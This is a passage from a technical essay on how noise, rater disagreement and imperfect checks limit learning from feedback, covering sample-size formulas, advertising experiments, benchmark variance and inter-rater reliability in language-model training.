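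It is often unclear what a correct step would be for an agent. For example, whether a search query was good depends on what the search returns. Of the 42 papers Zhang examined most closely, 32 try to address this lack of intermediate checks. Some give the critic information that the agent lacks, such as the right answer. Others have a language model review the finished episode and generate alternative versions of it. Zhang warns that knowing the outcome doesn't by itself separate good decisions from luck, and that hypothetical alternatives need checking against real ones.

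### Shortening the horizon

The number of steps in a task can limit learning even when data are plentiful and results arrive without delay. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner works from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The datasets contained up to a billion steps for each of four difficult simulated robot tasks, 1,000 times the usual amount. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the hardest, which involved moving eight cubes. Performance often stopped improving well below 100%, and using a model 35 times larger did not fix this.

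To find out why, Park and colleagues built a lock with a long row of positions and two possible actions at each. The right action moves the learner forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The data covered every position and action, so the learner did not have to explore. They compared ordinary one-step TD learning with a version that adds up n actual rewards before it relies on a prediction:

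target = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

With 4,096 positions, one-step learning passes value estimates through a chain of about 4,096 links, while learning with n = 64 uses about 64 links. If every link added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the totals would be about 41 and 0.64. The experiment showed this pattern on locks with 256 to 4,096 positions. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's predictions were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Its performance also fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

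The same change improved results on many of the robot tasks. On others, the improvement came from splitting the policy into one part that chooses a subgoal and another that works out how to reach it. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, shortens both the chain of predictions and the stretch each policy has to plan. It was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though no method mastered them all.

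Adding up n recorded rewards credits an action with the results of whatever the recorded behaviour did next, so the method works best if that behaviour was nearly optimal over short stretches. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more basic limit for methods that learn only from fixed-length segments: even with unlimited data, the best policy and a worse one can become indistinguishable. For example, a detour might lose 5 points now and earn 100 points fifty steps later, but a learner that scored only ten-step segments would never count the later gain when scoring the detour.

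## How many trials it takes to tell good from bad

When a task has only one action, the learner knows which action led to the result, but the result may still depend more on chance than on the action. A coin that lands heads 52% of the time is hard to tell from a fair one even after a thousand flips. A learner comparing two policies has the same difficulty, and the number of trials it needs depends on how noisy the results are and how much the policies differ.

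### The sample-size formula

The standard deviation, σ, measures outcome noise, which is roughly how far a single result lies from the policy's average. It includes chance in the world, chance in the policy's own choices, noise that builds up over an episode, and variation between human raters. The gap, Δ, is the true difference between the two policies' average results.

Chance can lead the learner to declare a difference where none exists. The probability of this mistake is the level of the test, which researchers usually set at 5%. Chance can also hide a real difference. The probability of detecting one is the power of the test, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

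1. The average of n trials has a standard error of σ/√n. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), because their variances add up.
2. If the policies are equally good, the measured difference will be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time. The learner therefore declares a difference only beyond that threshold.
3. If the true gap is Δ, the measured difference varies around Δ. It passes the threshold 80% of the time if Δ is 0.84 standard errors above it.
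4. Δ must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, or 2.80 × σ√(2/n).

Solving for n gives the number of trials for each policy:

n = 2 × 2.80² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ²

If each trial either passes or fails and the pass rate is near 50%, the standard deviation σ is about 0.5. Telling a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time then takes about 390 trials of each. Telling 52% from 50% takes about 9,800 of each, because the number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gap, and a gap one fifth as large takes 25 times as many. Raising the power from 80% to 90% increases the constant from 15.7 to 21, which adds only about a third more trials. Running more trials does not remove a checker's systematic errors.

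A learner can also check the results as they arrive and stop once one policy is clearly ahead. The threshold for stopping then has to be higher, because each extra check adds another chance of being misled by noise. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, cite a classical result by Abraham Wald. If the learner knows both averages but not which policy has which, stopping early cuts the average number of trials to about a quarter when errors must be very rare. Learners seldom know the averages, and for normally distributed results they show that without this knowledge the saving disappears when errors must be very rare. Stopping early is still useful because a developer who doesn't know Δ can't calculate n in advance.

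### Choosing among many candidates

With more candidates, the learner has to rule out each of them. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, consider K arms that each pay 1 or 0. The learner has to find an arm whose average is within ε of the best, with a probability of error of at most δ. They prove that, for some sets of arms, any method needs on the order of

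(K/ε²) × log(1/δ)

trials on average, and an existing algorithm achieves this. Doubling the number of candidates doubles the trials. Reducing the chance of error from 1% to 0.01% also only doubles them.

This is a worst case, in which many candidates are almost as good as the best. Kaufmann and colleagues derive a bound that depends on the actual gaps. For normally distributed results with the same σ, it is

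trials ≥ 2σ² × (1/Δ₁² + 1/Δ₂² + … + 1/Δ_K²) × ln(1/(2.4δ))

where the gap for the best candidate is its lead over the runner-up, and the gap for every other candidate is its distance from the best. Each term in the sum gives the minimum number of trials for one candidate.

Suppose ten policies have success rates of 60%, 58% and, for the other eight, 40%. With σ = 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, a learner trying to find the best one needs at least about 2,650 trials of each of the two leaders but only about 27 of each of the others, or about 5,500 in all. Testing all ten equally often would take at least 26,500. To get by with fewer trials, the learner has to drop the weak policies early, which requires more than one round. If results take two years to arrive, running all 26,500 trials at once may be quicker.

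A learner also needs fewer trials if it knows the candidates' averages but not which candidate has which. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that the K × log(1/δ) in their bound then becomes K + log(1/δ). For 100 candidates (K) and a 0.1% chance of error (δ), this reduces the value from about 690 to 107.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

The highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly because of luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 policies 100 times each, and every policy has a true success rate of 50%. Each measured rate has a standard error of five percentage points, and the highest of the 20 will be about 59% on average. That would look like a nine-point improvement, but in another 100 trials the same policy would score 50% on average.

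Real candidates usually differ in quality, but the winner's score is still too high on average, because luck partly determines which of several similar candidates comes first. The bias shrinks with the standard error. With 2,500 trials per policy, the best of the 20 would score about 52%. The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of trials and score it on another.

The same thing happens when developers evaluate a model many times during training and publish its highest score. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a report on training agents, recommends comparing averages and their errors over whole sets of benchmarks instead of the best score from many evaluations.

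### Twenty-five advertising experiments

In online advertising, feedback can be quick and objective but still teach a learner little. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analyse 25 field experiments in which large American retailers and brokerages spent a total of $2.8 million on digital advertising. The companies randomly assigned people to see the ads or not, and recorded what each person bought or whether they opened an account. Half the campaigns lasted two weeks or less, and most reached hundreds of thousands of people or more.

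Even so, the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser with an estimated return of 20% could not rule out a loss of 30% or a profit of 70%. The intervals were so wide because most people buy nothing in a given two-week period and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation of sales per person is commonly about ten times the average.

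*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, describes a typical retail campaign that costs $0.14 per person. The retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as gross profit, so a healthy return of 25% requires the ads to raise sales by $0.35 per person. Average sales are $7, with a standard deviation of $75. The sample-size formula gives the number of people needed in each group.

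| Comparison | Gap in sales per person | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% return or no effect at all | $0.35 | 720,000 |
| 25% return or breaking even | $0.07 | 18 million |
| 10% return or breaking even | $0.028 | 113 million |

Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks, where one person-week is one person observed for a week. Of the 25 experiments, ten were large enough to reliably detect any effect on sales from a campaign that broke even. Three could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. None could reliably distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, and the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to do so.

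A small experiment can also mislead an advertiser when it detects an effect. Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment with 200,000 people would miss the typical campaign's effect 74% of the time. The standard error is about $0.34, so an estimate must exceed about $0.55 to be significant in their one-sided test. The true effect is $0.35, so every significant estimate is at least 57% too high, and the average significant estimate is more than twice the true effect.

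Counting sales for longer would not solve the problem. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, explain that if an ad's influence fades, later weeks add little to the measured effect but as much noise as earlier weeks. Advertisers therefore tend to count sales for only one to four weeks after a campaign and miss any later ones.

Dropping the random assignment would provide far more data, but the comparison could be badly wrong. Suppose an ad costs half a cent per viewer and earns $30 for each extra sale. It breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the people who saw it were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than the people who didn't, that difference would be 600 times as large as the effect the ad needs to break even.

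Companies have spent heavily on advertising for decades without learning how much of it pays. Lewis and Rao report that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts, as one would expect if results seldom show which firms are spending the right amount. They caution that their figures may not apply to small firms or new products, where advertising can have a larger effect relative to sales. The experiments were also not designed to be as precise as possible.

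### Learning more from each trial

A learner can reduce the number of trials by testing a larger change, which increases Δ. One retailer in Lewis and Rao's data raised its spending from $0.11 to $0.39 per person between campaigns, and the standard error of its estimated return fell from 57 percentage points to 15. But a company that wants to know whether to spend a little more still has to measure a small Δ.

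The alternative is to reduce σ. In a paired comparison, both policies face the same circumstances. In a card game or simulator, a developer can arrange this by reusing the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of chance events, so that both policies get the same cards or weather. If their results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the number of trials needed falls by the same proportion.

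Sharing a random seed does not work well for comparing language models, because two different models turn the same random numbers into different text. Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that fixing the seed helps only with exactly the same model. Developers can still give both models the same questions, which removes much of the noise from differences in question difficulty. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise from the models' random choices.

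On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of two models that get about half the problems right must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to 8 points, and so does averaging several answers to each question. Doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points. Getting to 4 points by adding problems instead would take almost eight times as many problems.

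Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same model, using 500 software-repair tasks. One run scored higher throughout, but the difference was not meaningful in an unpaired analysis. When the results were paired by task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five successive versions of each model raised it to 3.5, well past the usual threshold. The averaging required five times as many answers but no new tasks.

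If two policies can't face the same circumstances, earlier data may help. A person who spent a lot last month will probably spend more than average this month, whether or not they see an ad. CUPED, a method that Alex Deng and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2013, subtracts this predictable part:

adjusted result = result − θ × (earlier result − average earlier result)

The best θ is the slope of a line that predicts a person's later result from their earlier one. The adjustment does not bias the comparison, because random assignment makes the earlier results equal on average in both groups. The remaining variance is σ²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is now the correlation between a person's earlier and later results. Deng and colleagues found that the adjustment roughly halved the variance in experiments on the search engine Bing. The table gives the trials still needed as a share of the original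 number.

| Correlation | With pairing | With adjustment for earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 19% |

Adjusting for past data does little to reduce noise when those data predict outcomes poorly. Lewis and Rao adjusted for earlier sales and other customer information where they could, but their confidence intervals were still very wide.

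CUPED uses a control variate, a quantity with a known average that varies along with the result. AIVAT, which Neil Burch and colleagues developed for evaluating poker programs, uses them to correct for luck during the game. Suppose that before the last card, a player's hand is worth an estimated $100, averaged over all the cards that might come. The actual card raises the estimate to $400, and the player goes on to win $500. AIVAT counts $300 of that as luck and records a win of $200. It makes the same correction for the program's own random choices, since the evaluator knows how likely each choice was.

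These corrections average to zero even if the estimates of the hands are poor. A bad estimate therefore removes less noise but does not bias the result, whereas a bad value function in TD learning gives the learner systematically wrong credit. In no-limit poker, AIVAT cuts the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. It works because the evaluator knows the odds of every card, whereas an advertiser doesn't know the odds that a customer's washing machine will break down this week.

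Larger batches also reduce noise in training, but they use more trials rather than fewer. A policy gradient averages its update over a batch of B trials, so the noise in the update falls as 1/√B. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a simple model of the trade-off in 2018:

number of updates = S × (1 + N/B)

Here S is the number of updates the learner would need without any noise, and N, the noise scale, is larger when individual trials are noisier. With S = 100 and N = 1,000, batches of 100 trials take 1,100 updates and 110,000 trials. Batches of 1,000 take 200 updates and 200,000 trials, and batches of 10,000 take 110 updates and 1.1 million trials. If each batch is one round, a developer who waits a long time for feedback might accept the extra trials to save rounds, but once batches are a few times larger than the noise scale, enlarging them further saves hardly any rounds.

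Random errors in policy-gradient updates partly cancel over many updates, so a learner can improve steadily with batches much too small to show with 95% confidence that any single update helped. The sample-size formula matters more when a developer has to decide whether one training method is better than another.

### Noise in claims about language models

Many published improvements to language models are too small to distinguish from noise with the number of runs used. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models on mathematics benchmarks, using 20 random seeds for each. On AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, scores varied by up to 15 points between seeds.

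They then retested several models that other developers had trained from the same small DeepSeek model using reinforcement learning. The original averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Three versions from a project called Open-RS averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, although the project had reported strong gains. Only DeepScaleR improved significantly across the benchmarks, reaching 37.0% on AIME 2024. Averaging over seeds does not remove the noise from having only 30 problems, and another 30 might have favoured a different model.

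Reinforcement learning produced clear gains when it started from a weaker model. It raised one base model's score on a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems from 64.3% to 79.4%, a gain far larger than the variation between random seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues' results therefore cast doubt on small reported gains but not on reinforcement learning as a whole.

Those seeds affect only how a finished model answers. Training the model again with a different seed can add more variation, which a developer has to account for when claiming that a training method is better. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, puts the standard deviation between training runs at about five percentage points in its own experiments. It calculates that establishing a gain of five points would take 16 runs of each method, with 44 for three points and about 99 for two, in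 line with the 15.7 σ²/Δ² formula. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), scores varied more between three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed than with any change to the data or training recipe that the paper tested.

Other set-ups are much less noisy. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, scores averaged over several benchmarks had a standard deviation of about one point across repeated runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports less than half a point for a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write code, and up to one point for a smaller model. With a standard deviation of one point, detecting a two-point gain takes four runs per method instead of 99.

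Developers therefore need to measure σ for their own set-up, and they often underestimate it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If so, reaching the reported precision would take about three to six times as many trials. Two or three repeat runs give only a rough estimate of σ. If three runs have a standard deviation of one point and the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half a point to six points.

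## What disagreement between human judges limits

When people do the scoring, some of the noise in a result comes from the scorers. Two readers can give the same essay different marks. Averaging many marks removes only independent mistakes, and if the readers want different things, the average may not match any reader's judgment.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two editors read the same 100 stories and each rejects five, but they never reject the same story. They agree on the other 90 stories, so their agreement is 90%. Two editors who each rejected five stories at random would agree slightly more often, on 90.5% of the stories on average.

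Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters gave their verdicts at random but kept their own acceptance rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The figures for the two editors come from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), which compares them with other cases.

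| Both accept | Only one accepts | Both reject | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 80 | 15 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

Kappa can be low even when raters are careful, because it also depends on how common each category is. Two raters who are each right about 95% of items, with independent errors, have a kappa of 0.81 if half the items are good, but 0.45 if only 5% are good. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this effect becomes noticeable once one category makes up more than about 60% of cases.

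Reliability is the usual measure of agreement on numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than between the raters. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean reliability of 0.34 for a single reviewer, so about two thirds of the variation in scores came from the reviewers. The mean kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.17.

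None of these measures shows whether the raters are right, since raters who share a mistake also agree.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Disagreement limits how well any model can score when developers test it against human verdicts. Suppose raters choose the better of two answers, one answer really is better, and each rater picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is

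a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) ÷ 2

If raters agree 73% of the time, p, the probability that a rater is correct, is about 0.84. A perfect model would match a single rater only 84% of the time, because the rater would be wrong the other 16%. A model exactly as accurate as a rater would match that rater 73% of the time.

The equation also has a solution at p = 0.16, because raters who were wrong 84% of the time would agree just as often. Using the formula therefore means assuming that raters are right more often than not.

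The formula also assumes that every item is equally hard. If all raters got the same 46% of comparisons right and guessed on the rest, they would also agree 73% of the time, but even the best model would match a single rater only 73% of the time. In general, if raters' errors are independent and most raters are right on each item, the ceiling lies between the agreement rate a and the value from the formula.

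Disagreement also makes real improvements look smaller. If a new model's answers are better in 60% of comparisons, raters who are right 84% of the time will prefer them in about 57%. The measured lead over 50% shrinks from ten points to about seven, so detecting it takes about 2.2 times as many comparisons. This multiplier is 1/(2a − 1), where a is the rate at which two raters agree, here about 73% if their errors are independent. If they agree only 55% of the time, the multiplier is ten.

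To train InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that these labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group whose judgments were not used in training agreed 77.3% of the time.

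Ouyang and colleagues also split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models, which predict labellers' preferences, on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. They were nearly as good at predicting a labeller's choice as another labeller would be. The highest possible accuracy could be anywhere between about 73% and 84%, so we can't tell from these figures how much the models could still improve.

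### How a model can be better than its raters

Disagreement between raters limits how well a model can score against individual raters, but the model can still become more accurate than any one of them. If three raters are each right 84% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 93% of the time. With five such raters, this rises to about 97%.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that single labellers comparing summaries agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. If labellers and researchers were equally accurate and all made independent mistakes, the formula would predict 78% for the majority. The observed gain was nearly as large, which suggests that many of the labellers' mistakes were independent.

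A model can benefit from averaging across raters even if only one person rates each item. Suppose 84% of raters prefer a clear answer to a muddled one. A reward model trained on many such comparisons learns that the clear answer is more likely to win. It can then score the clear answer higher every time, even though 16% of raters mistakenly chose the muddled one.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the same effect with chess. They trained models to predict the next move in games by human players below a certain rating. A model that samples moves in proportion to their predicted probability copies the players' blunders along with their good moves. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely move, has the effect of a majority vote. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and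 up to 1300 both played at about 1500.

A model trained on games by chess players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data, since a vote corrects an error only when enough players avoid it. If most players fall for the same trap, the vote will choose the losing move. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) gives uncorrelated errors as the condition for this kind of improvement.

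Human raters can also share errors, and a developer may not notice them when the same people provide the training data and judge the finished model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that a good result in such a test shows only that the model has learned to satisfy those raters. When picking the best of four texts, its authors agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% of the time on summaries, compared with 25% expected by chance. With agreement that low, the labellers' approval was weak evidence that the model did what the researchers wanted.

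### Pooling raters

For numerical scores, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the reliability of one rater. If r is 0.40, differences between items account for 0.4 of the variance and differences between raters for 0.6. Averaging five raters leaves the item variance unchanged and divides the rater variance by five, to 0.12. The reliability rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.77.

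| Raters | One rater's reliability: 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The 0.34 column matches the average reliability for journal reviewers. For grant reviewers, *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites reliabilities of 0.19 in the sciences, 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences, and about 0.23 in medical research, although one study found 0.80. With a reliability of 0.20 per reviewer, a funder would need 36 reviewers per application to reach 0.9.

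Choosing reviewers more carefully may not reduce disagreement much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They tested whether disagreement depended on factors such as reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, and most of the effects were small.

In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested how consistent pooled judgments are by sending 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, which did not know about the experiment. Nearly every submission had at least three reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across 882 papers, the two committees' average scores before discussion had a correlation of 0.575. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts about 0.61 for three reviewers if a single reviewer's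 reliability is the journal average of 0.34.

The two committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of the papers, or 23.0%. If they had decided at random with the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%, which gives a kappa of about 0.35. About half the papers that one committee accepted (50.6%) would have been rejected by the other. The committees agreed on 77% of all papers but only about half of the accepted ones because most submissions were rejected by both.

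The 23.0% may understate the disagreement, because it counts 118 papers as agreements that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remainder. But treating certain borderline decisions as consistent lowers the original figure to 16.0%.

A 2014 experiment gave similar results. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%), although the conference was then less than a fifth as large. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees and reproduced the 2021 rate with three reviewers on each.

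The two committees disagreed most about which papers were best. They chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special recognition, with only three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that accepting fewer papers would make the decisions more arbitrary. A learner that copies only the attempts human judges rank highest faces the same difficulty.

### Mistakes and differences of taste

Suppose 60% of readers prefer plain prose and 40% prefer ornate prose. Two random readers will agree 52% of the time, as often as two people who want the same thing but each misjudge 40% of texts. Following the majority would correct the misjudgments in the second case, but in the first it would produce plain prose for everyone and disappoint 40% of readers.

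The agreement rate doesn't show why raters disagree, but other evidence can. A rater who judges the same item differently the second time is not expressing a stable taste. If raters agree after discussion, at least one of them had probably missed something, although one may also have given way to the other. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they discussed. If disagreements fall mostly between two groups of people, the groups may have different standards.

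One such division appears in creative writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three language models and writers trained in graduate writing programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Twenty-eight readers with the same kind of training and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, making 10,920 judgments.

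When the models were prompted with instructions and examples, trained readers' odds of choosing the AI excerpt for its quality were about one eighth of their odds of choosing the human one. General readers chose the AI excerpt in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. Agreement on writing quality, measured by kappa, was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers.

As a group, the general readers clearly preferred the AI excerpts, so they weren't simply choosing at random, even though their kappa was only 0.08. Pooling hundreds of them would measure that preference precisely and give the opposite answer to the experts. A developer therefore has to decide whose judgment should count before deciding how many people to pool. The results don't show how much of the disagreement among general readers came from individual tastes and how much from careless choices.

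Experts can agree much more closely. In *RAVEL* (2026), 36 writing experts scored texts by language models, with two scores per text, and reached a kappa of 0.71. They gave scores instead of choosing between two texts, and each expert scored nine responses to the same instruction. Both features may have raised agreement, so the figure is not directly comparable with the one for literary excerpts.

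Disagreement between doctors seems less a matter of taste. HealthBench (2025) tests how well language models answer health questions. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who decided whether answers met specific criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Because they judged that most answers met the criteria, they would often have agreed by chance, and correcting for this gives a kappa of only about 0.37.

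Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other on macro F1, depending on the theme. This measure gives the two verdicts equal weight and equals 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4.1, used as an automatic grader, scored 0.709 against the physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret this score as limited by the physicians' disagreement.

Little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others, since differences between individual physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguous (28.0% of cases) than when the medical question itself had no settled answer (13.4%) or when neither problem was present (13.2%). Adding the missing facts might therefore reduce disagreement, but these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

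No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion between physicians from each physician's own inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia (cells that look abnormal but are not cancerous) repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If the HealthBench physicians are similarly inconsistent, much of their disagreement is random error that pooling their grades would reduce.

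### One standard or several

Some researchers argue that developers should model disagreement instead of averaging it away. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that reducing physicians' labels to one correct answer treats a model that sides with the minority as wrong. Keeping every label would show that some physicians agreed with the model. A reward model could also predict the verdicts of each group of raters, so that a writing assistant could serve both readers who like ornate prose and those who prefer plain prose. In the invented example, knowing each reader's taste would raise the share of satisfied readers from 60% to 100%.

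Feedback also depends on who the raters are, which a single average does not show. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

A single standard makes more sense when a disagreement has a right answer. If 30% of doctors misread a drug's dosage, a model that learned to satisfy them would be dangerous. Borgohain and Mariathas cite Mutisya and colleagues' suggestion that relying on expert opinion instead of clinical guidelines may increase disagreement in medical tests. Modeling each group separately also requires more data. Dividing 30,000 judgments equally among ten groups leaves 3,000 for each, which makes the estimates of each group's preferences noisier. Some decisions also can't vary by audience. For example, a conference has to either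 accept a paper or reject it.

Whether to average ratings depends largely on whether raters still disagree when they have the same information and time to discuss it. If they do, and each rater answers consistently, averaging hides a real difference in judgment. Few of the studies above test both conditions.

A shared standard may also be hard to write down. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, 2026) tested about 1,200 concepts, many concerning qualities of writing. One language model labeled texts according to an instruction, and another tried to work out the instruction from the labels. Some concepts, such as a comic voice, seemed likely to remain hard to convey even between much larger models. People had moderate to high agreement on 76% of these. A written guideline can therefore fail to convey a standard to a model even when human raters share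 it.

### What training on human judgments has achieved

Labellers who agreed with each other only 73% of the time were good enough to train a much better assistant. They preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. When GPT-3 was given examples in its prompt, the figure was 71%. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the improvement was not specific to the people who trained it. InstructGPT's training also included answers that labellers wrote themselves, so their comparisons do not account for the whole gain.

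Models trained on human judgments of creative writing have learned to recognise better texts, though imperfectly. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories labelled with human preferences. The best one correctly predicted the human preference in 78% of new pairs, against 73% for the best language model without such training.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used fewer but more expert judgments. Professional writers had edited paragraphs written by language models, and each edit implied that the new version was better than the old. The researchers trained a reward model on 1,000 such pairs and tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five collections. It matched the human judgments 74% of the time. GPT-4o, given no examples, matched them 41% of the time, which is worse than chance, partly because it tended to choose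 AI text over human writing. On the collection of crowd judgments, the reward model scored only 51%, about chance, so training on professional writers' preferences had not taught it to predict the crowd's.

They then had language models produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts and used the reward model to choose the best. Nine professional writers compared the chosen version with the original draft and a random edit. Their preferences matched the reward model's 66% of the time, or 72% when its scores differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale. The reward model agreed more closely with the majority of three writers than with individual writers, which is expected if it has learned the preferences they share. The team still considered the edited texts far below expert quality.

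Training on examples of good writing had a larger effect. In the study of 50 authors' styles, Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of them. The trained readers had strongly preferred the human excerpts before ChatGPT received this training. Afterwards they favoured the AI excerpts on writing quality, with an estimated 58% chance of choosing one, compared with 70% for general readers. No reader had to score the books used for training, so disagreement between judges affected only the evaluation.

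## Random and systematic errors in the check

Unlike human judges, an answer key or a set of unit tests normally gives the same answer the same score every time, but that score can be wrong. An answer key with a misprint rejects the right answer on every attempt, and repeating the check won't reveal the mistake. Verifiability depends on how closely the check matches the goal, not on how consistent it is.

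### When checking is easier than solving

The sudoku in Wei's example is easy to check because its rules apply only to the finished grid. Once a checker has gone through the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, they know for certain whether the solution is correct. Wei's other example, a diet, is hard to check because its goal is better health, which nobody can judge from the menu. Researchers have to wait while people follow the diet, then compare them with similar people who ate something else.

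In many tasks, only part of the goal is easy to check. Tests can show that a program sorts particular lists correctly, but no set of tests covers every list it should sort. In mathematics, a program can compare the final number with an answer key, but a teacher would also want valid reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used the language model Claude to judge a sample of answers from a model with seven billion parameters, and found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with the right final answer. Accepting these answers was a mistake only if the developer wanted sound reasoning as well as the right number.

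### False positives and false negatives

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts that a verifier accepts. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right attempts that it rejects. Youden's index combines the two:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

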